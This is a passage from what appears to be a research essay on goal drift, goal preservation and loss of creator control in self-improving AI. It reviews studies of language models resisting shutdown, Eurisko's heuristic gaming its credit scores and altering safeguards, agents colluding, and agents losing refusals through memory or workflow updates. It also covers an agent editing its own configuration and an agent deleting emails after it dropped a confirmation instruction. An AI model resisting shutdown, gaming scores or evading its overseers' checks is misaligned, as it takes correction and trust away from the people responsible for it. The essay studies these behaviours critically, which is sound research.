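Even a creator who stays has only indirect influence over an open-ended system. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which things can go wrong. The ideal objective is what the creator wants, the explicit incentives are what the process rewards, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents try to achieve. A cleaning robot that earns its reward by pointing its camera at the wall instead of cleaning exploits a gap between the first two. In open-ended development that gap is usually wider, because the incentive is only a guess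 about which conditions will lead to something valuable. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet one of its many results was a human intelligence capable of mathematics, which has no obvious connection with either. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the creator of such a process to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products.

A creator could tighten the rules, but doing so may limit the system's creativity. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they share. The open society may invent terrible weapons along the way, while the restrictive one may make very little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know whether anyone can resolve this tension between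 creativity and control.

They do suggest a way to measure part of it. Researchers could run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies turn out much alike, the seed and early surroundings determined much of the outcome. If they diverge widely, a creator who wants a particular kind of result will have to keep steering.

### Goals that come from growth

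In 2010, Chalmers thought that a creator's control over a machine's values depends on how the machine is made. Someone who directly programs an agent to maximise expected utility can control its values by writing the utility function. With learning or evolution, the creator can influence the final values only through the starting state, the procedure and the course of the process. Chalmers worried most about evolution, because systems that evolved by maximising their own reproduction aren't especially likely to defer to another species. But he thought creators could keep some control by rewarding or selecting the behaviour they want.

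Human beings are the best evidence of how far the results can stray. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and people evolved desires that tended to lead to it. Birth control lets them satisfy sexual desire without having children. Hunger once kept people alive, but Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

Someone could object that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at the same values whatever happened to it. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral, while David Hume thought reason was compatible with any values at all. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends a view close to Hume's, the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain.

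But if Kant was right, the creator still wouldn't have control, because a Kantian machine would drop any value it found irrational, including ones its creator had carefully taught it. The creator might not understand why, and wouldn't have chosen the outcome, though it could be excellent.

### How well a creator can check the goals

One way to check a system's goals is to look inside it. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, counts this among the unsolved philosophical problems, because it is unclear how to determine what a system values from its physical or computational structure. Ecoffet and colleagues add that, in practice, current methods for examining neural networks suit particular designs, and an open-ended system might invent one they don't suit. The other way is to watch what the system does, which leaves the ambiguity of Yudkowsky's sponge. A system with bad goals may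 also have a reason to hide them.

The creator doesn't have to find every error, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have flawed goals, but the flaw would hardly matter. A system would be dangerous only if its goals were badly wrong, for example if it cared far too little whether people lost all power over their future. Thorstad doubts that such large errors are likely, because the standard examples come from very simple systems. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave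 sensible moral reasons.

That answer shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do if it could carry out such a plan and nobody was asking, since a system that cared only about approval would give the same answer. Thorstad is probably right that wide experience prevents many errors like the one about keys. But a growing system will keep meeting situations that its earlier experience didn't cover. The checks need to be better if nobody can correct the errors they miss.

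### Why a system might protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Everything it does from then on works against its original goal. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to guard its goals. *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper the lecture is based on, concludes that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions.

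*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates the reasoning with a paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It chooses whichever option will lead to more paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises this by holding that some things, such as staying in operation and keeping one's goals, help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

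Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to have the value zero. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, if it expected never to use that part. Or it might add a desire for revenge and let others know, to deter attacks. The paperclip maximiser might also change its goal if a more powerful AI ordered it to, provided that obeying would lead to more paperclips. In the last two cases the agent changes its goal to serve the goal it already has.

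Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent will protect its goals. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. Suppose it adds up its expected utility *u* over all future steps *k*, with each step counting 10 percent less than the one before:

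V = Σ 0.9^*k* × *u*ₖ.

A score of 1 for ever is then worth 10. Suppose also that good chess earns 0.6 a step, which is worth 6, and that an agent with no interest in chess would play aimlessly and earn 0.05 a step by the old measure, which is worth 0.5. These figures are invented, but the three kinds of agent are the ones that Everitt and colleagues define:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later self to play | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
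|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | either way | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | as well as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present goal | as its new goal leads it to | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. It may then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, and might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent protects its goal, and it would also resist a creator who wanted to correct the goal. An agent therefore protects its goal only if it foresees what a change will do to its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present goal. In the mathematical model, the agent always knows the consequences of changing itself, but a real system often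 would not.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, go further and deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of their paper illustrates the dispute with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall stays unpainted, but by the second day she no longer wants to paint it. According to Southan and colleagues, she therefore never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. The critic replies that she fails when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then.

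The two sides seem to have different agents in mind. Marian presses the button if she judges tomorrow by what she wants today, as the realistic agent does, but she has no reason to press it if failing at an abandoned goal doesn't matter. Southan accepts that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, so a creator needs to know which kind of agent a growing system tends to become. Another commenter expects it to guard its goals, because people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. This is a guess about engineering that instrumental convergence can't settle.

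An agent with several goals might also let one of them override its interest in protecting itself. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports his finding that such agents are biased towards preserving their desires and keeping their options open, but that nothing guarantees they will. It also argues that an early shutdown hinders any goal that takes time to achieve. This seems right, but an agent can accept that setback for the sake of something it values more. Omohundro himself describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

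A lot then depends on whether the system values letting its creator correct it. A system that cared enough about this would accept changes to its other goals, and by Omohundro's reasoning it would also protect its willingness to be corrected. The creator would need to get this value right before the system became able to resist correction.

There is some evidence that current models resist shutdown, though it isn't clear that they do so to protect goals. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and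 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 percent.

The models had been told to finish the task, so they may simply have been choosing between two conflicting orders. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why they were being shut down. Nobody in these experiments tried to change the models' goals.

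### Systems without settled goals

A system can protect a goal only if it has one. A young system might have only a few reflexes and some competing tendencies, and in Weinbaum and Veitas's account of open-ended intelligence, its values form as it develops. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that the usual scenarios assume a unified agent with one overriding goal that determines everything else it does. An agent with a loose collection of values might not have such a definite goal to defend.

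Omohundro argues that growth pushes a system to settle its goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one city to the next, paying for petrol without ending up better off. A system that examines its own design would try to remove such inconsistencies. A theorem in economics implies that a system with none left will behave as if it were maximising some utility function.

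This argument gives a system a reason only to make its preferences consistent at any one time. Those preferences can still change from year to year, and the argument doesn't determine which utility function the system will end up with. Petersen also asks how a system could learn its final values at all, since judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require some other standard.

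A system might also fix its goals too soon. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will want to stop learning if learning would change its utility function, because its later self would pursue different goals. A seed that was still learning what its creator wanted could therefore lock in an incomplete version of those wishes.

So a system without settled goals has less reason to resist correction, but the correction may not last, because later experience can undo it. A system's goals can change with experience early in its growth and the system can protect them later, so the argument doesn't contradict itself by including both. The creator's best opportunity to correct the goals comes after they are definite enough to check and before the system starts to protect them. If the system protects its goals as soon as they form, that interval doesn't exist.

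### When the creator can no longer overrule the system

A creator can still correct a system that protects its goals, as long as the creator is stronger. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI unsure of winning a conflict with humanity has less motive to start one and more to cooperate. Suppose an AI values cooperation at 30, victory at 100 and defeat at 0. It will fight only if it puts its chance of winning above 30 percent. Until then it may behave well whatever its goals are, so the creator can learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do once it is stronger.

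In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Gans argues that an AI might choose not to become that strong. He models the world as a jungle in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. In this model, anyone who switches on an AI has a control problem if the AI's interests differ from theirs, it wants more resources than they and all weaker agents have, and it is more powerful than they are.

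A paperclip AI could face the same problem. Gans assumes that it can become more powerful only by switching on another AI that specialises in accumulating power. The specialist would use whatever it seized to gain still more power, and the paperclip AI would be one of its first victims. If the paperclip AI can make 1,000 paperclips with its resources and none without them, it will leave the specialist switched off. It would still use research AIs, which can't seize anything in this model. It would have to trade for its materials, so people would be no worse off.

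This result assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing separate AIs with different goals. A seed AI, however, is supposed to improve itself directly. If it can do that and keep its original goals, the control problem returns, and Gans acknowledges that his paper can't settle whether it can. He also considers whether an AI could give the specialist a safer goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over, but thinks the specialist would carry on because it could never be sure it had collected enough. But an AI might become better than people at solving the problem of controlling a specialist, and it would then hold back only until it found the solution. Chalmers mentions that it might not wait even that long if a crisis required a powerful successor at once and left no time to get its values right.

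Gans's conclusion also relies on goal protection, since the paperclip AI holds back only because it cares about future paperclips. An AI that didn't mind what became of its goals would have no such reason for caution. The caution helps the creator only if it begins early. An AI that is already stronger than its creator may refuse to build anything stronger than itself, but this won't restore the creator's power to correct it.

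### Slow and fast growth

The faster a system grows, the fewer chances its creator has to correct a mistake. Suppose finding and fixing an error in the system's goals takes a year. In the growth equation, with the same starting speed as before and *k* equal to 2, the fourth doubling of capability takes about seven and a half months, so the system more than doubles in capability before the creator finishes one correction. If *k* is 0.5, each doubling takes more than eight years, which leaves time for several corrections.

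Fast growth also shortens the period in which an AI cooperates because it might lose a fight. The system could go from too weak to protect its goals to too strong to overrule before anyone tested it in between. It would have less time to acquire new goals from experience, but rapid changes to its own code could alter its goals just as much.

Slow growth gives the creator, governments and competitors more time to notice problems. Chalmers suggested slowing the process by giving the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He thought this was very far from foolproof. Slow growth also carries a risk, because people may come to depend on the system. A company that has let an AI run its operations for ten years may still be able to switch it off but unable to afford the resulting losses. The company would have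 lost much of its control without any conflict, through decisions that each seemed reasonable.

### Whether a creator ought to keep control

Some people think a creator has no right to this kind of control. Cortese (2014) argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that it would be unethical to create a seed AI without letting it form its own ethical system. He thinks any intelligent agent able to change itself longs for autonomy, so holding it to fixed goals violates what matters most to it. He considers it even worse to restrict such a mind to human moral beliefs when people made it to surpass human thought.

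For the same reason, Cortese opposes creating a superintelligence that decides humanity's fate, since people also value determining their own lives. But an AI free to form its own ethics might decide to run human affairs. He proposes raising human intelligence along with the AI's at every step, so that neither gets far ahead. The AI would have to regard this as a necessary part of improving itself, a goal its creator would have chosen for it.

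Some self-modifying systems probably would not long for autonomy, either. People do, but they have an evolutionary history that a seed lacks. Before the creator writes the seed, no one exists whose wishes the creator could override, and parents also pass on values that their children didn't choose. Cortese's objection is more convincing against a creator who later rewrites goals that a grown mind has come to care about.

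Ecoffet and colleagues give a better reason for giving up control. If people had kept to the aim of reproducing as much as possible, they would have discarded love, justice and creativity wherever these got in the way. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth comes from people's ability to go beyond what evolution selected them for, and a creator who holds a mind to its original purpose might prevent something equally valuable. The comparison is imperfect because human creators could lose everything they care about, while evolution has no interests and lost nothing when people turned to other things.

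Keeping control doesn't ensure that the controller will use it well. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), an essay on the values that AI should have, argues that nothing would force a purely obedient superintelligence to benefit most people. Even a dictator now needs living subjects who can work, but would not need them in a fully automated economy. Perfect obedience would protect people from errors in the machine's goals, but not from the bad goals of whoever gives the orders.

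The power to stop a system raises the most serious objection, because the system might be conscious. Chalmers thought switching off a simulated world of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide. Pausing a conscious system and keeping it intact would presumably harm it much less than deleting it.

A creator who keeps control of a system for too long can still give it up later, but may be unable to get it back after giving it up too early. This is a good reason to keep the powers to steer and stop the system at least until someone can check its goals. But if the system has interests of its own, the delay harms those interests, and the creator may have no reliable way to tell whether it has any.

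## How a system's goals change while it changes itself

The argument that a creator loses control assumes that a system's goals depend on what it later experiences and how it changes itself. Evidence on this comes from two older programs, Eurisko and Tierra, and from recent language-model agents that update their own memory, tools or parameters. All of them came to behave in ways their creators had not planned, but it is harder to establish that their goals changed, because the same behaviour can have several causes.

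### What counts as goal drift

Goal drift occurs when what a system tries to achieve changes without its creator choosing or approving the change. Suppose a creator builds a tutoring program to help pupils understand algebra, and for months it does. The program also records which lessons get good ratings, and long lessons do best. If it starts trying to keep pupils online after they have understood the lesson, its goal has drifted.

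Three other cases can look much the same from outside. If the creator told the program to maximise exam marks, and it drilled old exam questions from the first day, the goal was wrong from the start. If the program had always aimed at a high average in the mark book and then found that it could edit the mark book, it would be gaming a score without any change in its goal. If it came to care whether pupils enjoy algebra, and the creator was glad of this after learning how it happened, the creator would approve of the change on reflection. The creator needs to know the history because a persuasive system might talk its creator into approving almost anything.

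Suppose a tutoring system starts editing the mark book instead of teaching. Its goal may have drifted, or it may have the same goal as before and have only now learned how to game the marks. One way to tell is to give the earlier version of the system everything the later version knows. If the earlier version then edits the mark book too, only the system's knowledge has changed. If it goes on teaching, the later version has a different goal. The test is hard to run on a language model, because notes that supply new facts may also change what the model tries to do.

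A system that behaves well on one occasion may not keep its goals as it changes itself. In a research agenda on AIs that improve AIs, Pope separates first-order values, which make a model do what people want in a single interaction, from second-order values, which keep it doing so over many rounds of learning. Developers mostly train for first-order values. Pope tentatively considers changes to a model's training data riskier than changes to its learning algorithm, since most of the model's behaviour comes from the data.

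Small errors in the data can also add up. Pope imagines a model that is slightly biased against a group of people and cleans its own training data by removing texts it finds implausible. If each round wrongly removes 10 percent of the favourable texts about the group and 5 percent of the hostile ones, a collection that starts with equal numbers of each will be 37 percent favourable after ten rounds. This assumes that the bias stays the same, but a model that retrains on the remaining texts would probably become more biased each time.

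### Eurisko and Tierra

In *EURISKO* (1983), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described a program he had created that could rewrite its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to try generalising anything that had often worked. Eurisko rated each heuristic's worth on a scale up to 1,000, and a new one called H59 quickly reached 999. Lenat could not at first see what was so good about it. He then found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The journalist Johnson (1984) wrote in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that it had in effect "learned how to cheat".

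H59 is a case of score gaming, like the coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers its fault detector relied on. H59 scored well by exploiting Eurisko's way of rewarding discoverers, which had not changed. Nothing suggests that Eurisko intended this. But if Lenat had not noticed, a useless rule would have kept almost the highest worth rating in the system, and those ratings helped decide which ideas survived.

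Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics could modify any safeguard he put in the code. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not change. Eurisko also created a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, this heuristic was among the first it deleted, so the fault needed no repair.

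Lenat corrected Eurisko so often that its record can't show how the program would have developed without supervision. In its best-known project, Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing to design a fleet for a war game, and won a national tournament in 1981. Lenat reviewed the results after about every twelve hours of computing, roughly a hundred times in all, deleting heuristics he thought bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win.

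Tierra, created by the biologist Thomas Ray, left much more to chance. Ray wrote one small program, the ancestor, which copied itself into other parts of a shared memory. Of its 80 instructions, 48 performed no operation (Ray, 1995). In groups of four, they marked twelve places in the code so that the program could find its beginning, its end and its copying routine. Random mutations altered the copies, which competed for memory.

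Ray did not design the parasites that soon appeared, or any of the kinds of program that followed. The parasites lacked much of the ancestor's code and could not reproduce alone, but they could use a neighbouring program's copying routine. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Later, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, as did cheats that invaded those groups.

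*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways of running evolution on a computer. In one, the researcher writes a fitness function, a score that decides which programs reproduce. Many surprises arise here because the researcher asked for something other than what they wanted, so the goal was wrong from the start. In the other, which Ray used, the researcher sets no target, and whatever copies itself persists. The paper collects 32 results from 90 submissions, but they were selected for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such things happen.

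Tierra is good evidence that a seed's code does not determine what its descendants will do, but it is weaker evidence about their goals. No program in Tierra represented a goal. If we count whatever a program's behaviour led to as its goal, the ancestor and the parasites both had the goal of making more copies of themselves, though the parasites did it in a new way.

### Agents that learn from their own records

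Language-model agents are a better test, because their creators train them to behave in particular ways and can measure whether they still do. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as a set θ of four parts that can change: the model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it goes through. After each task, an update rule *f* produces the next version,

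θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*),

where τ is the record of what the agent did and *r* is the feedback it received. Creators choose *f* to improve performance on the tasks. If those tasks never include a harmful request, nothing in the loop rewards the agent for continuing to refuse one.

The clearest results come from two coding agents whose underlying models did not change. The first wrote down strategies during three rounds of repairing ordinary software. The second revised its workflow over 20 rounds to do better on programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both for harmful code and compared the answers with those from before the changes. As a simple remedy, they also tried telling the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety.

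| Part that changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out the request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out the request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The model refused much less often after the memory change, and deleting the notes would completely reverse this drop. The cause is less clear, because unrelated text of the same length might also have reduced refusals, and the comparison with an empty memory doesn't rule this out.

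In the second system, the new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them in a way that favored detailed answers. For a harmful request, the most detailed answer tended to be the most harmful, so the whole system became more dangerous even though none of its parts had gained a new goal.

An agent can also learn from its memory to please people at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. They then gave these histories to seven leading models along with a new case. In one, a medical agent whose earlier patients had liked being reassured told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in about 72 percent of cases when they had the histories, and in none when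 they didn't.

That comparison leaves little doubt that the histories caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would collect such histories on their own. The models may also have read the past cases as evidence of what their employer wanted. If so, their goal hadn't changed, but they had a false belief about how to achieve it. Telling them to use the histories only for reference cut the rate to about 51 percent, which suggests that this misreading explains some of the cases but not all.

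In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles the example of the drifting tutor. But each test had only ten queries, so a single answer moves the score by ten points.

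Models that retrained themselves changed gradually. One system, Absolute-Zero, invents programming problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested two of its models every ten steps over 200 training steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout, although the problems contained no openly harmful material. In one of the published Absolute-Zero models, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. Another agent, which had learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

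Some of what Shao and colleagues call misevolution is carelessness rather than change, since nothing indicates that the agents had once been more careful. When agents wrote tools for one task and reused them in another, the result was unsafe in 65.5 percent of cases on average. When asked to import code with malicious parts hidden in it, the most careful model refused only 7.28 percent of the time, but it refused 69 percent of the time when it was also told to check whether the project was safe.

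### Easy problems and successful collusion

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that experience can push an agent past a tipping point, after which it abandons its training for self-interested strategies. In their first experiment, they used two standard methods to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. DPO shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO lets it make several attempts and reinforces the better ones. The agents then faced a series of easy problems they could solve without the tool, then hard ones.

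Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units from earnings, and answering directly subtracted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Because the tool reduces earnings by an extra 0.5, it raises average earnings only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 points on an easy one. The table shows results on the hard problems before the easy ones and after the longest series of easy ones. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the change in average earnings per hard problem.

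| Model | Tool use | Correct answers | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% | −0.12 |
| With DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% | −0.52 |
| With GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% | −0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% | −0.29 |

All four models used the tool less and lost money as a result, so if they had become self-interested, they served their own interests poorly. A simpler explanation is that they carried over a habit from easy problems to hard ones, where it did not work. Tool use fell furthest in the GRPO model, even though its training had rewarded tool use directly. The experiment therefore shows that a few examples can outweigh a trained habit, which matters for safety even if no goal has changed.

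The second experiment comes closer to a conflict of interest. Eight agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. If at least a set number joined in, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent, and otherwise it shrank by 20 percent. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. If *q* is the chance that enough others join, colluding pays on average when

1.2*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*) > 1,

which means when *q* is above one half. Han and colleagues had trained some of the agents not to collude. With a threshold of four, untrained agents initially colluded 76.8 percent of the time, those with DPO 57.1 percent and those with GRPO 35.7 percent.

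These rates then rose over three rounds. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third, and their written reasoning referred to the previous round's success. We would expect this from agents that wanted more capital all along and had learned that others would join them. If seven agents each collude independently 35.7 percent of the time, at least three of them will do so in about 48 percent of rounds, so the eighth agent has a nearly even chance of succeeding if it colludes. One success could be enough to make it decide to collude. Training against collusion had made the agents hesitant, but they were still willing to collude.

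When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts to collude failed and collusion declined, often almost to zero by the third round. Experience strengthened the trained behaviour because it brought better results in this setting.

In a third experiment, the effects of training lasted. Eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some with orders to raise it and the rest to lower it. Han and colleagues counted how often an agent failed to propose a move in its assigned direction. These violations increased over time for the original Qwen3-4B and for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low for a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its role, across 87 scenarios it had not seen in training. The test scenarios were similar to the training ones, and six rounds is a short time, but the result is evidence against the idea that experience always weakens the effects of training. Pope also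 cites a study in which a language model kept nearly all its performance on earlier tasks when old examples made up just 1 percent of its new training data. That study tested skills, and restraint may not last as well.

### Whether a closed society must become unsafe

A more sweeping claim comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people, and stay safe. Let π\* be the distribution of outputs that human standards would favour, and P*ₜ* the distribution that the system produces after round *t*. They measure the loss of safety by

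D(π\* ‖ P*ₜ*) = Σ π\*(*z*) log [π\*(*z*) / P*ₜ*(*z*)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *z*. It grows when the system rarely produces things that the standards favour.

The argument has two steps. The first concerns the information I that the system's state Θ*ₜ* contains about human standards. If the system learns only from its own output, then

I(π\*; Θ*ₜ*₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θ*ₜ*).

An isolated system can't learn anything more about what people want, just as AlphaZero couldn't learn who the world champion is. But it won't necessarily lose what it already knows about what people want.

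The second step gives a reason why safety might decline. If a kind of safe behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that a training set of *N* of the system's own outputs contains no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 1,000, this is 37 percent. Wang and colleagues then assume that behaviour missing from the training set, along with anything similar to it, becomes rarer in the next version. That seems plausible for rare refusals, but it remains an assumption about how models learn, so they have described a way for safety to decline without proving that it must. AlphaZero, for example, improved in complete isolation and did not become more dangerous.

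Their measure also counts some harmless changes as losses. If a system once declined dangerous requests in many ways and now gives the same polite refusal every time, it has moved away from π\* but is no less safe in the ordinary sense.

Wang and colleagues ran two closed systems for 20 rounds, both built on the model Qwen3-8B. One trained on questions it set itself, and the other accumulated a shared memory. In the first, the harmfulness rating of answers under attack rose from an already high 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both systems also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. Wang and colleagues compare each system only with its own earlier rounds. To show that isolation caused these changes, they would need to compare it with a similar system trained for just as long with human feedback.

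Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from Moltbook, a site like Reddit where AI agents post and comment. They describe agents that invented a religion called Crustafarianism, praised a call to "break the shackles" of human control, and added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. They treat the site as a closed society that had lost touch with human values. But they picked these examples by hand, and a language model trained on a great deal of fiction and forum banter might write such things from the start.

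Moltbook was not a closed system either. According to *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, a sign that people often prompted the posts. The paper's own dataset covers the site's first twelve days and contains 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments. A classifier rated two-thirds of the posts neutral and 19.5 percent positive, and found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 posts. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents on the site drifted from their assigned roles towards the general behaviour of their training data.

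Brach and colleagues included the kind of comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked. They trained the model Qwen2.5-14B on Moltbook posts, and its score on TruthfulQA fell from 36.6 to 18.7 percent with the heaviest training. The same amount of text from Reddit, where most posts come from people, lowered it to 21.4 percent. With the lightest training, the score was slightly lower after Reddit (20.9 percent) than after Moltbook (23.1 percent). Most of the decline therefore had little to do with whether AI agents wrote the text. The same could be true of Absolute-Zero's models, which Shao and colleagues compared only with earlier versions of themselves. Further training of almost any kind may weaken what a model learned before.

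### Two incidents with OpenClaw

Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its user's computer and accounts. One OpenClaw agent reportedly added instructions to its own configuration file every night, and nobody noticed for two weeks. If true, this would be a rare example of drift outside a laboratory, but the only source Sheth and colleagues cite for it is a page by CrewClaw, a vendor. They don't say what the new instructions were, how the agent had behaved before, or whether its user had asked it to improve itself. The incident is best treated as an anecdote, though it is technically plausible, because OpenClaw users can install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking.

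A second incident that Sheth and colleagues report shows how an agent can become harmful without learning anything or adopting a new goal. A user had told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction. The agent carried on with its task and began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

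### How much depends on experience

These cases are strong evidence that a system's behaviour depends on what happens to it after its creator has finished, but much weaker evidence that its goals do. Beliefs about what others would do can explain the collusion, a misapplied habit can explain the neglected tool, and a change in how the system combined its answers explains the more dangerous workflow. The refund agent may have come to value ratings for their own sake, or it may have thought they showed what its employer wanted.

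The language-model agents mostly lost trained restraint. Their models had learned from human writing how to produce harmful code, and their creators had then trained them, with varying success, to refuse. The system that revised its workflow carried out more than half of the harmful requests before it changed anything. When experience weakened the refusals, it exposed an ability the models already had. This is different from a mind growing new goals from a minimal seed. Eurisko and Tierra began with far less than these models, but in both of them the test that decided what survived stayed the same.

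For a creator, the distinction may matter less than it seems. An agent that still wants only to repair software, but will now write malware for anyone who asks, has partly escaped its creator's control without gaining a new goal. But the argument that control is lost depends on systems that first change their goals and then defend the new ones, and none of these agents tried to protect its new behaviour. One added sentence partly restored the refusals, and deleting a file of notes would have restored them fully.

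A more direct experiment would grow several copies of one seed in different surroundings, whereas the copying test that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed would vary only the random numbers. The researchers would then tell all the copies the same facts and put them in a new situation where different goals call for different actions. If copies that were equally capable and believed the same things still chose differently, their experience would have changed their goals.

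## Fixing the goals before growth begins

If a growing system's goals may shift with experience, its creator can try to set them in the seed and protect them from later changes. The creator could lock the goals so that the system cannot edit them, allow only changes that the system has proved will serve the goals, or build an agent that does not want to change its goals.

### AERA's protected motivations

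A protected core is a part of the system, usually its goals, that the system is not allowed to modify. Lenat gave Eurisko one after its heuristics had altered his earlier safeguards. AERA, the system that learned to conduct interviews, was designed with one. Nivel and colleagues excluded AERA's "management of motivations" from rewriting because a system that could rewrite it might break the constraints its designers had imposed.

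They also write that no outside operator can control AERA directly. People can give it only indirect instruction, which it "must evaluate in light of its own current knowledge", as a person would. This is consistent with the protected core because the creators write the top-level goals into the seed before AERA starts. After that, AERA senses an instruction as speech or some other event, and acts on it only if its models predict that doing so will serve a goal it already has. The prototype S1 moved a cube on request because pleasing the interviewer was one of its goals.

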